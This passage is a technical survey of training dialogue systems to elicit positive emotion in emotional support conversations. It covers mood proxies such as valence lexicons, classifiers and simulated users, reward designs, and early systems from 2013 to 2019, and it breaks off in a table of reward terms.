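# Positive emotion elicitation as a training objective for emotional support dialogue systems

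## What it means to elicit positive emotion, and how a system can be rewarded for it

In research on dialogue systems, which are programs that converse with people in ordinary language, positive emotion elicitation means producing replies meant to make the other person feel more positive. Researchers have pursued this goal since 2013, usually for distressed users. *Towards Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogs with Positive Emotion Elicitation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists care for the elderly, mental health support and customer service as uses. Much of the later work concerns emotional support conversation, in which a supporter tries over several turns to reduce a seeker's distress about a personal problem. The system plays the supporter.

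Training adjusts a system to raise or lower a number. A computer cannot observe a person's mood directly, so every system trained to improve mood relies on a proxy, taken either from someone's words or from a score that a person or program reports. How much a measured gain means depends largely on which proxy the researchers chose.

### Expressing, empathizing and eliciting

*Emotion Eliciting Machine* (Jiang, Zhu et al., 2021) illustrates the difference between expressing positive emotion and eliciting it. When a user writes "I'm so sad, but I can't cry," a chatbot instructed to sound happy may answer "I'm happy to hear that!", which would probably make the user feel worse. "I hope you feel better soon!" is more likely to help. Many emotional chatbots before 2021 took an emotion label as input and wrote a sentence to match it, whatever state the user was in.

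Empathy is a different aim. An empathetic reply shows that the speaker understands what the other person feels, and it may contain nothing cheerful ("No wonder you can't sleep"). Wang and colleagues object that systems that only empathize focus on what the user has already said, and so may never leave the negative topic. They also criticize systems that try to cheer the user up in a single turn, because the sudden change in mood feels unnatural when the system hasn't first shown understanding. They propose that systems empathize first and encourage later.

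By contrast, *HappyBot* (Shin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) treats an empathetic reply as one that improves how the user will feel next, which makes elicitation the way to achieve empathy. In one of its test conversations, a person recalls freezing when it was their turn to board a roller coaster. A model trained to produce positive-sounding replies answered, "That sounds like a lot of fun!" A model trained on the user's predicted next sentiment gave a better reply, even though it used a negative word: "Oh wow! I bet you were scared."

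### A message, a reply and the next message

Most of these works analyze a user's message, the reply to it, and the same user's next message as a unit. Jiang and colleagues write this as a triplet, U₁, R₁, U₂. If a scorer assigns the two user messages the numbers s₁ and s₂, the difference s₂ − s₁ estimates the reply's effect. For example, if the sad message above scores 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the user's next message scores 0.60, the reply gets credit for a change of 0.45.

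A researcher can also use the level s₂ by itself. A user who goes from 0.15 to 0.40 has improved more than one who goes from 0.80 to 0.85, but still ends much lower. Training on the level favors conversations that were cheerful to begin with, while training on the change favors those that started badly, because they have more room to rise.

### Turning words into a mood score

Psychologists call the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a feeling its valence. They often also describe emotions by arousal, which runs from calm to excited, and dominance, which runs from feeling controlled to feeling in control. A valence-arousal-dominance (VAD) lexicon is a list of words, each scored on all three dimensions.

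Many dialogue researchers use the word valence scores from Mohammad (2018), *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*. He showed English speakers four words at a time and asked which was most, and which least, associated with happiness, pleasure and the like. A word's valence is the share of times people picked it as most positive minus the share of times they picked it as least positive, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. "Happy" and "love" score 1.000, "toxic" 0.008 and "nightmare" 0.005. The list covers 20,007 terms. Mohammad (2025), in *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, extends it to about 55,000 and changes the scale to −1 to 1, so scores from the two versions can't be compared directly. For example, the −0.896 that *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026) gives for sadness equals 0.052 on the older scale.

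A program scores a whole message by averaging the scores of its words, counting a repeated word each time it occurs. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) scores social media posts this way. If only the two emotional words are counted, "I love my sister, but this month was a nightmare" scores (1.000 + 0.005) / 2, or about 0.50, the same as a message with no feeling in it. Negation causes a larger error, because "I am not happy" scores 1.000 when "happy" is the only scored word.

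Mohammad himself warns against using word scores to draw conclusions about a single sentence, and against treating a speaker's word use as their emotional state. He recommends comparing large amounts of text instead. A dialogue system that scores one message at a time goes against the first warning, and a mood reward based on that score also goes against the second.

An emotion classifier avoids some of these problems because it takes the whole text as input. It learns from labeled examples to output a probability or score for each emotion, or simply for positivity. Jiang and colleagues used one with outputs from 0 to 1. To check it, they counted scores below 0.35 as negative, scores above 0.65 as positive and the rest as neutral, and compared these labels with five annotators' judgments of 200 online comments. The classifier's accuracy was 0.71. The annotators agreed only moderately with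 each other, so part of the error comes from the task itself.

That check compares the classifier with readers, but it doesn't show whether readers can tell what a writer felt. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this directly. They asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, then had other people and five language models label the same posts. Agreement with the writers' own labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The language models did better than the human readers on most emotions, though still not well.

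Word lists also perform unevenly. Munin, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*, compared word-based valence with speakers' reported feelings. When people talked to a camera about strongly positive or negative events in their lives, the correlations were between 0.51 and 0.64. In half-hour conversations between strangers getting to know each other, no correlation held up in both samples. They tested five dictionaries other than the VAD lexicon, and the choice of dictionary made little difference. A field study of everyday speech, *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language*, found mostly weak links with momentary emotion, between 0.11 and 0.25 in size where they were significant. Emotional support shares its subject matter with the monologues and its form with the conversations, so it is hard to say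 which result it should resemble.

### Imitation and reward

Dialogue models are usually trained by imitation. The model receives a recorded conversation up to some point and assigns a probability P to each word of the reply that a person gave. Training raises those probabilities by lowering a loss, the average of −log P over the words of the reply. The value of −log P is 0.69 for a word given probability 0.5 and 0.11 for a word given probability 0.9. The loss does not include the user's feelings, but imitation can still teach a model to elicit positive emotion if somebody selects training conversations in which the replies seem to have helped.

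In reinforcement learning, the part of the system that chooses what to say, called the policy, produces its own reply instead of having to copy a recorded one. A scoring procedure gives the reply a number, the reward, and training makes high-reward replies more likely. Shin and colleagues used REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods. It compares the reward R with a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward in that situation, and adjusts the probability of each word in proportion to the difference. With a baseline of 0.6, a reply with a reward of 0.8 becomes more likely and one with a reward of 0.4 becomes less likely.

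Training on reward alone can make responses less readable, since a string of happy words may score well without being good English. Shin and colleagues therefore combined the reward with imitation, minimizing λ × (reinforcement loss) + (1 − λ) × (imitation loss), where the researcher sets λ.

Other designs combine several rewards in a weighted sum. For example, one might combine a mood reward, which represents how good the user feels or how much their mood has improved, with a coherence reward, which represents how well the reply fits the conversation. Suppose a user writes "I failed my driving test again", and the system compares two replies (all scores in the table are invented).

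| Reply | Mood | Coherence | Total at weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total at weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are wonderful and everything will be amazing!" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| "Twice is rough. Which part went wrong this time?" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

With equal weights, the second reply scores higher. Once the weight on mood passes about 0.56, the first scores higher, even though the replies and the information about the user are the same.

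Weights can also be misleading, because a reward's influence depends on how much it varies between replies as well as on its weight. If every candidate reply earns a coherence reward between 0.70 and 0.75, a coherence weight of 0.5 can shift the total by at most 0.025, so differences in the total come almost entirely from mood. Weights inside a training loss need similar caution. Wang and colleagues add two emotion terms to the imitation loss with weights of 5 and 2, which they chose by trying combinations, but these weights reveal little about each term's influence without its typical size.

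### Where mood can be read

A mood score can come from the system's own reply, from the next message in a recorded conversation, from a predicted next message, from a simulated user, or from a real user. Sources later in this list generally reflect a person's feelings more closely but are harder to obtain.

Scoring the system's own reply requires only the reply and a scorer, so it works at every step of training. The score can show that a reply sounds positive, but not how it affects anyone. For example, a scorer given only the words "I'm happy to hear that!" is likely to rate them highly. Wang and colleagues use emotion terms of this kind, which compare the word scores of the system's reply with those of the user's opening message and don't use any later message from the user.

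The next message in a recorded conversation is useful because a real person wrote it after reading a real reply. Researchers can use it to sort millions of exchanges into those that seem to have gone well and those that do not. It cannot be used to score a reply the system has just generated, because nobody has answered that reply. A positive message also may not be caused by the reply before it. People write "thanks" because a conversation is over, or cheer up for unrelated reasons. When Wang and colleagues collected Chinese web conversations that ended on a positive note, they removed those about renting, job hunting and blind dates, which tend to close with "thanks" or "good" whether or not anyone's mood has improved. A keyword filter catches the obvious cases but probably few others.

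When a system generates a new reply, there is no recorded user reaction to it, but a model can predict one. Shin and colleagues predicted the sentiment of the user's next message without generating the message. To evaluate their system, Jiang and colleagues generated a likely next message and scored it with a classifier. Both methods rely on how people tended to respond to similar replies in the data, and the errors from each step add up. Shin and colleagues first trained a classifier that was about 91 percent accurate, used it to label user messages, and then trained a predictor on those labels, which was about 71 percent accurate. A policy trained against such a predictor may also come to favor replies that the predictor scores too highly.

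A simulated user is a model that plays the seeker, and it can do so for a whole conversation. Researchers can score its messages or have it report a mood directly. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) have it report a mood. They give a language model a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. The simulator updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 after every reply, and the final score divided by 100 is the reward. They call these rewards verifiable, meaning that each score follows from explicit reasoning steps in the simulator. No person's feelings enter the calculation during training, though they cite evidence that the final scores correlate with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships.

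Simulated users may not react as real people would. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 real participants and finds that the simulators are too cooperative, show too little realistic frustration, and give uniformly more positive feedback. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports politeness markers such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2 percent of simulated users' turns, compared with 19.9 percent of real users' turns. Both studies concern systems that carry out tasks for a user, so the figures may not transfer to emotional support. The bias is still worrying, because a simulator that responds too positively would overstate how well a supporter is doing.

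The remaining source is the real user, who can supply a message or a rating. The user's actual answer to the system's reply doesn't have to be guessed, but somebody still has to score it, which brings the usual problems of scoring. A rating is the most direct evidence available, but Munin and colleagues point out that people looking back on an experience give too much weight to its peak and its end, while asking them repeatedly during it may dampen the ratings. A single rating also cannot separate the effect of the reply from what would have happened anyway. Separating the two requires a comparison group. The rating also covers only the moment of asking, and a user who feels better at the end of a chat may feel no better the next day.

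In this literature, "human evaluation" often means ratings by annotators rather than real users. Jiang and colleagues had five annotators score how far they agreed that a reply "elicits a positive emotion", and Shin and colleagues had crowd workers rate empathy, relevance and fluency. Both groups judged replies to sad messages written by other people, who never rated the replies themselves, so the scores are evidence of how a reply strikes an onlooker.

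## The first systems, 2013 to 2019: learning from replies that cheered people up

Early research on emotion in dialogue systems mostly concerned recognizing what the user feels and expressing emotion in the system's own words or voice. A few researchers also studied how systems affected users. Skowron and colleagues gave a text-based system a positive, negative or neutral personality. Each version affected users much as a person with that personality would, according to Lubis's *Eliciting Emotion Improvements with Chat-based Dialogue Systems* (2019). But a personality affects every reply in the same way, so it doesn't help a system choose the reply that suits a particular user at a particular moment.

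### Replies that came before joy

From 2013, researchers used recorded conversations to teach systems how to choose a reply. At first, they looked for replies after which someone seemed to feel better and trained systems to imitate them, without using a reward based on mood.

Hasegawa, Kaji and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting and Eliciting Addressee's Emotion in Online Dialogue*, started with 5.5 billion Japanese Twitter posts from March 2011 to December 2012. They linked replies to the posts they answered, which produced about 312 million dialogues averaging 3.2 posts each. To label the writers' emotions, they listed about ten clue expressions for each of eight emotions (anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust), such as "happy" and "glad" for joy. A program labeled a post when it found one of these expressions, unless the expression described someone or something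 else ("a frustrated teacher") or shared a sentence with a negation, a condition or a question.

Two people checked 100 labeled posts for each emotion and found at least 93 percent of the labels correct for every one. This precision limited the program to labeling about 10.7 million posts, roughly 1 percent of the total, so the method learns only from people who name their feelings outright.

Hasegawa and colleagues turned these labels into training data for elicitation by assuming that the reply just before a post caused the emotion in it. In their example, someone invites a friend to dinner, the friend declines because of a fever, and the first person answers, "Oh dear. I hope you feel better soon." Since "oh dear" is a clue for surprise, the program records the news of the fever as a reply that elicits surprise. The assumption seems right in this case, but it is less safe for joy, because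 someone who has just won a prize may write "I'm so happy" whatever the reply was. The label also records only that joy was present afterwards, not whether the person had become happier.

They first tested whether a program could predict the emotion a reply would elicit. Five people wrote replies meant to elicit a given emotion, and two others judged each one. Removing the replies that both judges rejected left 1,099 pairs of a message and a reply. A classifier that used only the reply reached an average F1 of 0.497 (F1 combines the share of correct predictions with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect). Adding the earlier message from the person receiving the reply raised it to 0.567. F1 rose from 0.519 to 0.649 for joy but fell slightly for fear. Using both the reply and the earlier message, the classifier chose the intended emotion for 620 of the 1,099 pairs, or 56 percent, compared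 with about 12 percent for random guessing among the eight emotions. So the effect of a reply, at least as its writers and judges imagined it, depends partly on what the person had said before.

To generate replies, they used statistical machine translation, treating a message as the source text and the reply as its "translation". Such a system has a translation model, which links phrases in messages to phrases in replies, and a language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of words is. Hasegawa and colleagues trained one pair of models for each emotion. The pair for joy learned from the 1.7 million exchanges that came just before a joyful post. Because even that was little data for this method, they mixed each specialized model with a general one:

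P(phrase) = α × P_joy(phrase) + (1 − α) × P_general(phrase)

A second weight, β, does the same for the language models. When both weights are 0, the system ignores the goal emotion, and when both are 1, it uses only the specialized models. For example, if "congratulations" has a probability of 0.30 in the joy model and 0.05 in the general one (both numbers are invented), α = 0.6 gives it a probability of 0.20. The two weights set the strength of elicitation, much as the weight on a mood reward does in later systems. Hasegawa and colleagues chose them separately for each emotion, in steps of 0.2. They based the choice on how closely the output matched the replies that people had written for the test, without using any measure of mood.

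The adapted system's replies still matched the reference replies poorly, scoring 1.05 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, compared with 0.64 for the general system. Such low scores don't necessarily mean the replies were bad, since many good replies to a message share no words with each other, but they make BLEU a weak guide for setting the strength of elicitation. Two workers then judged replies to 396 messages without knowing which system had produced them. Both agreed that the reply was acceptable and elicited the goal emotion in 92 cases (23 percent) for the adapted system and 74 (19 percent) for the general one. These totals cover all eight emotions, including anger and disgust, so they don't show how well the system elicited joy.

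Where the method worked, it seems to have learned which phrases go with which reactions. For example, when a user announced an award in a photo competition, the general system answered, "Sorry to say, only the first day", while the joy system congratulated the user on winning the gold prize. The joy system's reply was fitting, but the user was already happy.

### Choosing replies by the change that followed

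The method of Hasegawa and colleagues can elicit sadness as readily as joy. A group at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology narrowed the goal to positive emotion and defined success as a change in the user's feelings rather than a state. *Eliciting Positive Emotional Impact in Dialogue Response Selection* (Lubis, Sakti and colleagues, 2017) describes the group's first system, which searches a database of recorded exchanges and reuses a person's reply instead of generating text.

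The recordings came from SEMAINE, a collection of conversations between a person and one of four characters, each played by a hidden human operator: cheerful Poppy, angry Spike, gloomy Obadiah and sensible Prudence. Annotators watched the videos and moved a cursor to rate how positive or negative the user seemed from moment to moment, on a scale from −1 to 1. These ratings draw on more information than clue expressions do, because the annotators could see the user's face and hear their voice.

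Lubis and colleagues split the conversations into units of a user's message, the character's reply and the user's next message. They scored each reply by the change in the user's average valence from the first message to the second, and called this change the reply's impact.

When a new message arrives, the system chooses a reply in three steps:

1. It finds the 10 recorded messages whose wording is most similar, with rare words counting for more.
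2. Among these it keeps the 3 whose valence and arousal traces correlate best with the new user's.
3. It returns the reply with the highest recorded impact.

The second step is meant to match users in similar moods, but a correlation depends on the shape of the two traces, not their level. A user whose mood rises slightly from a low point can therefore match one whose mood rises slightly from a high point.

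Lubis and colleagues had already limited the database to replies by Poppy and Prudence, 1,105 units in all, because users tended to become more negative with Spike and Obadiah. For the message "Em going to London tomorrow", the comparison system, which used only the first step, returned "And where in Australia?" The full system returned "That sounds nice."

Crowd workers compared the two systems on 50 messages, with 50 judgments for each. The full system won on 66 percent of messages for positive impact, 66 percent for coherence and 70 percent for emotional connection. The judges also agreed with each other more when it won. However, Lubis and colleagues left out messages for which both systems gave the same reply, so the figures overstate how often the extra steps matter. The full system also added the second and third steps together, so either could have produced the gain. The London example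 suggests that some of the gain came from avoiding irrelevant replies.

### A network that tracks emotion, trained on chosen replies

*Eliciting Positive Emotion through Affect-Sensitive Dialogue Response Generation* (Lubis, Sakti and colleagues, 2018) moved from a database, which can only repeat old replies, to a neural network that writes new ones. The network, Emo-HRED, extends an existing design called the hierarchical recurrent encoder-decoder (HRED). In HRED, one part condenses each message into a list of numbers, a second keeps a running summary of the conversation, and a third writes the reply word by word. Emo-HRED adds a part that estimates the user's current emotion and passes the estimate to the part that writes the reply.

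In the thesis, Lubis gives the training loss as

loss = α × (emotion loss) + (1 − α) × (reply loss)

The reply loss is the usual imitation loss. The emotion loss is the mean squared difference between the estimated emotion and the annotators' traces for the message the user has just sent. α controls how much training emphasizes recognizing what the user feels now, and Lubis describes it only as a weight that decays. No term in the loss refers to what the user feels after the reply, so any tendency to cheer people up has to come from the training data.

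The group therefore made a "positive" version of SEMAINE. For each of 2,349 exchanges, at least three crowd workers compared the character's original reply with one chosen by the 2017 system and picked the one that would have the more positive impact. If neither would have a positive impact, they wrote a better one. In the finished set, 39 percent of the replies are original, 46 percent come from the 2017 system and 13 percent come from the workers. For the remaining 2 percent, the original reply and the system's reply were identical.

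This changed the evidence that a reply was positive. Lubis, Sakti and colleagues explain in *Affect-sensitive Dialogue Response Generation for Positive Emotion Elicitation* that the exchanges in this dataset run from agent to user to agent. Each exchange ends with the agent's reply, so when workers replaced a reply, no user had answered the new one in that conversation. The 2018 dataset therefore relies on what onlookers expect a reply to do, whereas the 2017 system ranked replies by a change that annotators had observed in a real user.

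The network could not learn English from fewer than 2,000 exchanges, so Lubis and colleagues first trained it on 5.5 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. They then used the SEMAINE exchanges to adjust only the parts that estimate emotion and write the reply. Twenty crowd workers rated each of 100 replies from 1 to 5 for how natural it was and whether it would have a positive emotional impact. The thesis includes ratings for both networks with both versions of the data, so readers can separate the effect of choosing the replies from the effect of tracking emotion.

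| Network | Training replies | Naturalness | Emotional impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRED | Original | 2.71 | 2.56 |
| HRED | Chosen as positive | 3.26 | 3.22 |
| Emo-HRED | Original | 3.38 | 3.22 |
| Emo-HRED | Chosen as positive | 3.27 | 3.39 |

Better examples raised the plain network's impact rating by 0.66, a large effect given that only the replies to imitate changed. But naturalness rose almost as much, so raters may simply have disliked replies that made no sense. For the network that tracks emotion, the same change raised impact by 0.17 and lowered naturalness by 0.11. When both networks learned from the chosen replies, tracking emotion also raised impact by 0.17, a statistically significant gain, and didn't change naturalness.

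The wording of the replies helps explain the ratings. When both models had trained on the chosen data, "good" made up 4.9 percent of the words in the plain network's replies and 13.5 percent in Emo-HRED's, excluding common function words. Emo-HRED answered "i'm glad to hear" to a user who was proud of having come so far. Lubis observes that the crowd workers wrote similar replies when they had little context, and calls the strategy suitable for small talk. It is less clear that it would suit somebody in distress.

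Lubis tested the objection that such a system merely sounds cheerful. The best version of Emo-HRED, which also used the sound of the user's voice, scored 3.78 for impact and 3.75 for naturalness. A "happy" system, which picked replies by Poppy and Prudence on similarity of wording alone, scored 3.32 and 3.52. Constant cheerfulness was therefore not enough to match the network. But the happy system searched a database while Emo-HRED wrote its own replies, so they differed in more than cheerfulness. In the best Emo-HRED's replies, "good" had also risen to 26.3 percent of the words counted. The result therefore doesn't show that the network had learned when a reply should not be cheerful.

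### Learning from a counselor

Crowd workers and actors may not be experts in comforting people, so for its next dataset the group recorded a professional counselor in 60 sessions with 30 participants. Each participant attended two sessions and watched a short news or documentary clip at each, one chosen to cause anger and the other sadness. The counselor then talked with them for the rest of the half hour to help them recover. The recordings total 23 hours and 41 minutes.

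Unusually for this literature, the participants reported their own feelings. They filled in a rating scale before and after the clip and again after the conversation. Later, while watching the recording, they traced their valence (how pleasant their feelings were) and arousal (how activated they were). The counselor traced the participants' emotions too, and the two sets of traces had an average correlation of 0.585 for valence and 0.044 for arousal. Even a trained listener who had been in the room could judge valence only moderately well and could hardly judge arousal.

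On average, the participants agreed that the conversation had improved their mood. No group watched the clip without having a conversation afterward, so some of the recovery may have happened anyway as the clip's effect wore off.

Lubis, Sakti and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Counselor Dialogue Clustering for Positive Emotion Elicitation in Neural Dialogue*, used these sessions to teach a network what kinds of thing a counselor does. Labeling thousands of utterances by hand is slow, and annotators often disagree. The group instead turned each of the counselor's 6,384 utterances into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and had an algorithm group similar ones. The network learned to predict the group of the next reply before writing it. Its loss has three parts:

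loss = (1 − α − β) × (reply loss) + α × (emotion loss) + β × (action loss)

The action loss penalizes the network for predicting the wrong group. Again, no part of the loss depends on whether the participant felt better afterwards. The network imitates every reply the counselor gave, on the assumption that an expert's replies are good.

The groups were rather coarse. Some contained agreement ("yeah", "right"), thanks, laughter or short signals of listening, but in the first attempt about two thirds of all utterances fell into a single group of longer sentences. The researchers split this group further, but its largest part still mixed opinions with questions. One would expect these longer sentences to contain most of the counselor's skill.

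The new network improved on Emo-HRED's perplexity, lowering it from 42.6 to 29.6. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the words of the counselor's recorded reply, and a value of 30 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. But the ratings barely changed. With 20 judges for each of 100 exchanges, emotional impact went from 3.79 to 3.80, naturalness stayed at 4.17, and engagement rose from 3.92 to 3.99. The new network's replies were about two and a half words longer.

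### What a single exchange leaves out

One reason may be that much of what a counselor does has no immediate effect on mood. Lubis gives the example of a user who says that work went badly. If the system replies, "I hope tomorrow is better!", the user may say "thank you". If it asks, "What happened?", the user explains that they missed a deadline. A method that scores the user's next message would count the question as a failure, even though the answer lets the system point out later that the work is nearly done. Data made of single exchanges therefore favors quick reassurance over finding out what is wrong. Later researchers made the related criticism that feelings fluctuate over many turns.

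*Dialogue Model and Response Generation for Emotion Improvement Elicitation* (Lubis, Sakti and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem by studying whole counseling sessions, and found four phases: opening, understanding, resolution and closing. In the understanding phase, the counselor asks about the participant's feelings, the event, any similar experience and their usual way of coping. In the resolution phase, the counselor encourages the participant to think of solutions, changes the subject to distance them from the event, or draws attention to their strengths. An expert labeled each of the counselor's turns, 48 percent as understanding and 41 percent as resolution, and the conversations moved back and forth between the two. If this counselor is typical, about half of the turns it takes to cheer someone up aren't yet meant to do so.

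These labels replaced the automatic groups. A simple statistical model chooses the next action from the counselor's last two actions, and the network generates a reply to match it. The loss again combines the reply loss with penalties for errors in predicting the emotion and the action. Crowd workers rated replies to 100 excerpts, each four turns long. Compared with Emo-HRED, emotional impact rose from 3.26 to 3.51 and naturalness from 3.56 to 3.77, while perplexity got worse, from 42.6 to 49.8. In the previous experiment, perplexity improved but the ratings didn't. Together, these results suggest that closeness to the recorded reply is a poor measure of emotional support.

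In one excerpt, about a man who may or may not have had to work such long hours, Emo-HRED continued, "it's quite interesting to understand that." The new system asked whether there was something the participant could do about it, which moves the conversation from understanding to resolution. But the only input to the model that chooses the action is the counselor's earlier actions, not what the user has written or how they feel, so it may turn to solutions when the user is still upset. Lubis and colleagues also acknowledge that a test of long-term support needs real users. In their evaluations, as in that of Hasegawa and colleagues, people rated replies to recorded messages rather than talking to the system about their own feelings.

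### What the discarded replies could have shown

Selecting successful replies has a further cost, which has to do with how often people give each reply. A model trained only on successes learns the probability of a reply given that it worked, and this depends on two things:

P(reply | message, success) ∝ P(reply | message) × P(success | message, reply)

Suppose people have answered the same message 1,000 times. In 900 cases they wrote "Cheer up!", and the user's mood improved in 180 of them (20 percent). In the other 100 they wrote "You did well to try", and the mood improved in 60 (60 percent). A model that imitates only the successful replies will say "Cheer up!" three times out of four (180 of 240), although the other reply works three times as often. Selection has helped, since "Cheer up!" made up 90 percent of the original data, but without the failures the model can't learn that this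 reply usually fails. Mixing in a general model, as Hasegawa and colleagues did, moves the output back toward the common reply.

The 2017 system avoids this problem because it ranks replies by their impact, not by how common they are. But it relies on a single recorded reaction, which may have had little to do with the reply.

In the thesis, Lubis took a step toward using failures as well as successes, which later systems did more fully. Impact-HRED has the same structure as Emo-HRED, but its loss takes account of how the user's valence changed after each recorded reply:

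loss = α × (emotion loss) + β × (change in valence) × (reply loss) + (1 − α − β) × (reply loss)

Lubis set α and β to 0.3, which gives the reply loss a total weight of 0.4 + 0.3 × (change in valence). If valence rises by 0.5 after a reply, the weight is 0.55, and if it falls by 0.5, the weight is 0.25. The network therefore still imitates a reply followed by a fall of 0.5 in valence, but less strongly. Training makes a reply less likely only when valence falls by more than 1.33 on a 2-unit scale, because the weight is then negative.

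The equation as printed does what Lubis intended, but the thesis's explanation of it reverses the sign, so that a fall in mood produces the higher loss. A higher weight on a reply's loss makes the network copy that reply more closely, so a system built from the explanation would copy replies more closely when they were followed by a fall in mood.

This network could learn from all four SEMAINE characters, including Spike and Obadiah, whose replies the 2017 database left out. When 20 judges rated each of 100 exchanges, it scored 3.46 for impact, compared with 3.10 for the plain HRED, and 3.83 for naturalness, compared with 3.37. Both gains were significant. On the counseling sessions, impact rose from 3.32 to 3.35, which was not significant. Lubis suggests that the characters' strategies are easier to recognize in a short excerpt than a counselor's. A professional's replies may also differ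 less from one another in their immediate effect, in which case the weighting would make little difference. Even the SEMAINE result is hard to attribute to the weighting, because the plain HRED also lacked the part that tracks emotion, which had raised impact ratings by itself in the earlier experiment.

The method, which Lubis calls reward optimization, is still a form of imitation because the change in valence is known only for recorded replies, not for those the network generates.

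## Predicted and simulated user feelings as training signals, 2019 to 2021

From 2019, researchers rewarded newly generated replies, which no user had yet answered, in three ways. They predicted the user's next sentiment, estimated a reply's value from real users' answers to other systems, or simulated the user with a second model. Others still trained the model to imitate recorded replies, but included the user's recorded reaction as an input so that they could later request replies likely to get a good reaction.

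### Predicting the next sentiment

Shin and colleagues built HappyBot's reward from BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of general text. They first trained it to classify text as positive or negative, using film reviews and EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of about 25,000 conversations in which one person describes an emotional experience and another responds. This classifier, which was about 91 percent accurate, then labeled users' messages in recorded conversations. They used these labels to train another copy of BERT to predict the sentiment of the user's next message from only the current message and the reply, which it did with about 71 percent accuracy.

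Some of the drop from 91 to 71 percent is unavoidable, because people react differently to the same reply. Shin and colleagues don't report how common each label was, which makes the 71 percent hard to judge. If 65 percent of the messages were positive, a program that always guessed "positive" would score 65 percent. The labels also contain errors. If the classifier mislabels 9 percent of messages and its errors are unrelated to the predictor's, the predictor gives the true sentiment about 67 percent of the time (0.71 × 0.91 + 0.29 × 0.09). The true figure may be lower, because film reviews and descriptions of situations differ from chat messages.

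The model that writes the replies first learned by imitation from EmpatheticDialogues and two collections of everyday conversation. Shin and colleagues then refined it with REINFORCE. For each conversation, the model samples a reply, and the predictor's score for that reply becomes the reward R. A simple linear model estimates the baseline at each word, so the loss for a reply of T words is

reinforcement loss = −(1/T) × Σ (R − baselineₜ) × log P(wordₜ)

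Every word in the reply receives the same reward. If "Oh wow! I bet you were scared" scores well, "wow" gets as much credit as "scared", and it takes many samples to tell which words helped.

Shin and colleagues set λ, the weight of the reinforcement loss in the mixed loss, to 0.25. The reward probably had less influence than this suggests, and HappyBot still learned mostly by imitation. For example, if a sampled reply gets a reward of 0.8 and the baseline is 0.6, the reinforcement loss pushes up the log probability of each sampled word with a weight of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The imitation loss pushes up the log probability of each recorded word with a weight of 0.75, which is 15 times as much.

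### Rewarding a cheerful reply or a cheered-up user

Any gain over imitation could come from happier wording alone. To test this, Shin and colleagues trained a second version of the model with the same mixed loss, but rewarded it for how positive its own reply sounded rather than how positive the user was likely to sound afterward.

For each of 50 dialogues, three crowd workers rated each model's reply from 1 to 5. One of the models learned to recognize the user's emotion while learning to imitate replies, and was similar in aim to Emo-HRED.

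| Training | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 3.01 | 3.17 | 2.97 |
| Imitation and emotion recognition | 2.98 | 3.25 | 2.95 |
| Reward for the reply's own sentiment | 3.18 | 3.19 | 3.14 |
| Reward for the user's predicted sentiment | 3.33 | 3.59 | 3.33 |
| Recorded human reply | 3.65 | 3.75 | 3.72 |

Rewarding positive wording produced about half of the total gain in empathy, which is plausible because many of the conversations are about happy events, where a cheerful reply is the right one. Rewarding the user's predicted sentiment (the look-ahead reward) raised empathy by another 0.15. Relevance hardly changed when the reply's own sentiment was rewarded, but rose by 0.41 with the look-ahead reward.

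Another explanation for the look-ahead model's success, suggested by the relevance result, is that its reward can reflect whether a reply is on topic as well as how the user will feel. Its predictor takes both the user's message and the reply as input, whereas the classifier that scores the reply's own sentiment takes only the reply. In one test conversation, a user said that a trip had turned out well, with no incidents. The model rewarded for positive wording replied that it hoped the user would get a refund, while the look-ahead model replied, "I bet that was a good surprise!" A reward for coherence might have corrected the first reply without any prediction of the user's feelings.

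The sample is also small, at 150 ratings per model. Shin and colleagues report neither the spread of the ratings nor a significance test, but if the standard deviation is about 1, the difference of 0.15 in empathy is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.12. Under the same assumption, the difference in relevance is more than three times its standard error.

The empathy question measured whether the reply showed understanding of the speaker's feelings, not whether the speaker would feel better. The experiment therefore supports look-ahead as a way to produce replies that seem understanding, but does not show whether it improves anyone's mood. In his master's thesis, *Learning to converse with empathy in open-domain dialogue systems* (2020), Shin analyzed the weaknesses of this first version and tried three other forms of the look-ahead reward. The best of these again scored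 highest on empathy, relevance and fluency.

### Rewards from real users' answers

A predictor is unnecessary if real people answer the system's replies. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) put more than 40 dialogue models on a website and recorded 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a model's reply. They wanted to improve general conversation rather than comfort distressed people, but took much of their reward from signs of enjoyment in the users' answers.

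The reward combined seven terms.

| Term | How Jaques and colleagues computed it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.5 if the system's reply has a question word, plus 0.5 if it has a question mark | 0.157 |
| Laughter | Number of times "ha" occurs in the user's answer | 0.153 |
| Words elicited | Number of words in the user's answer | 0.148 |
| Sentiment | Positivity of the user's answer | 0.142 |
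| Sentiment transition | Whether the user's most positive point came after the most negative one | 0.142 |
| Semantic similarity | Closeness in meaning between the user's message and the reply | 0.138 |
| Conversation length | Number of turns, with more credit for later replies | 0.120 |

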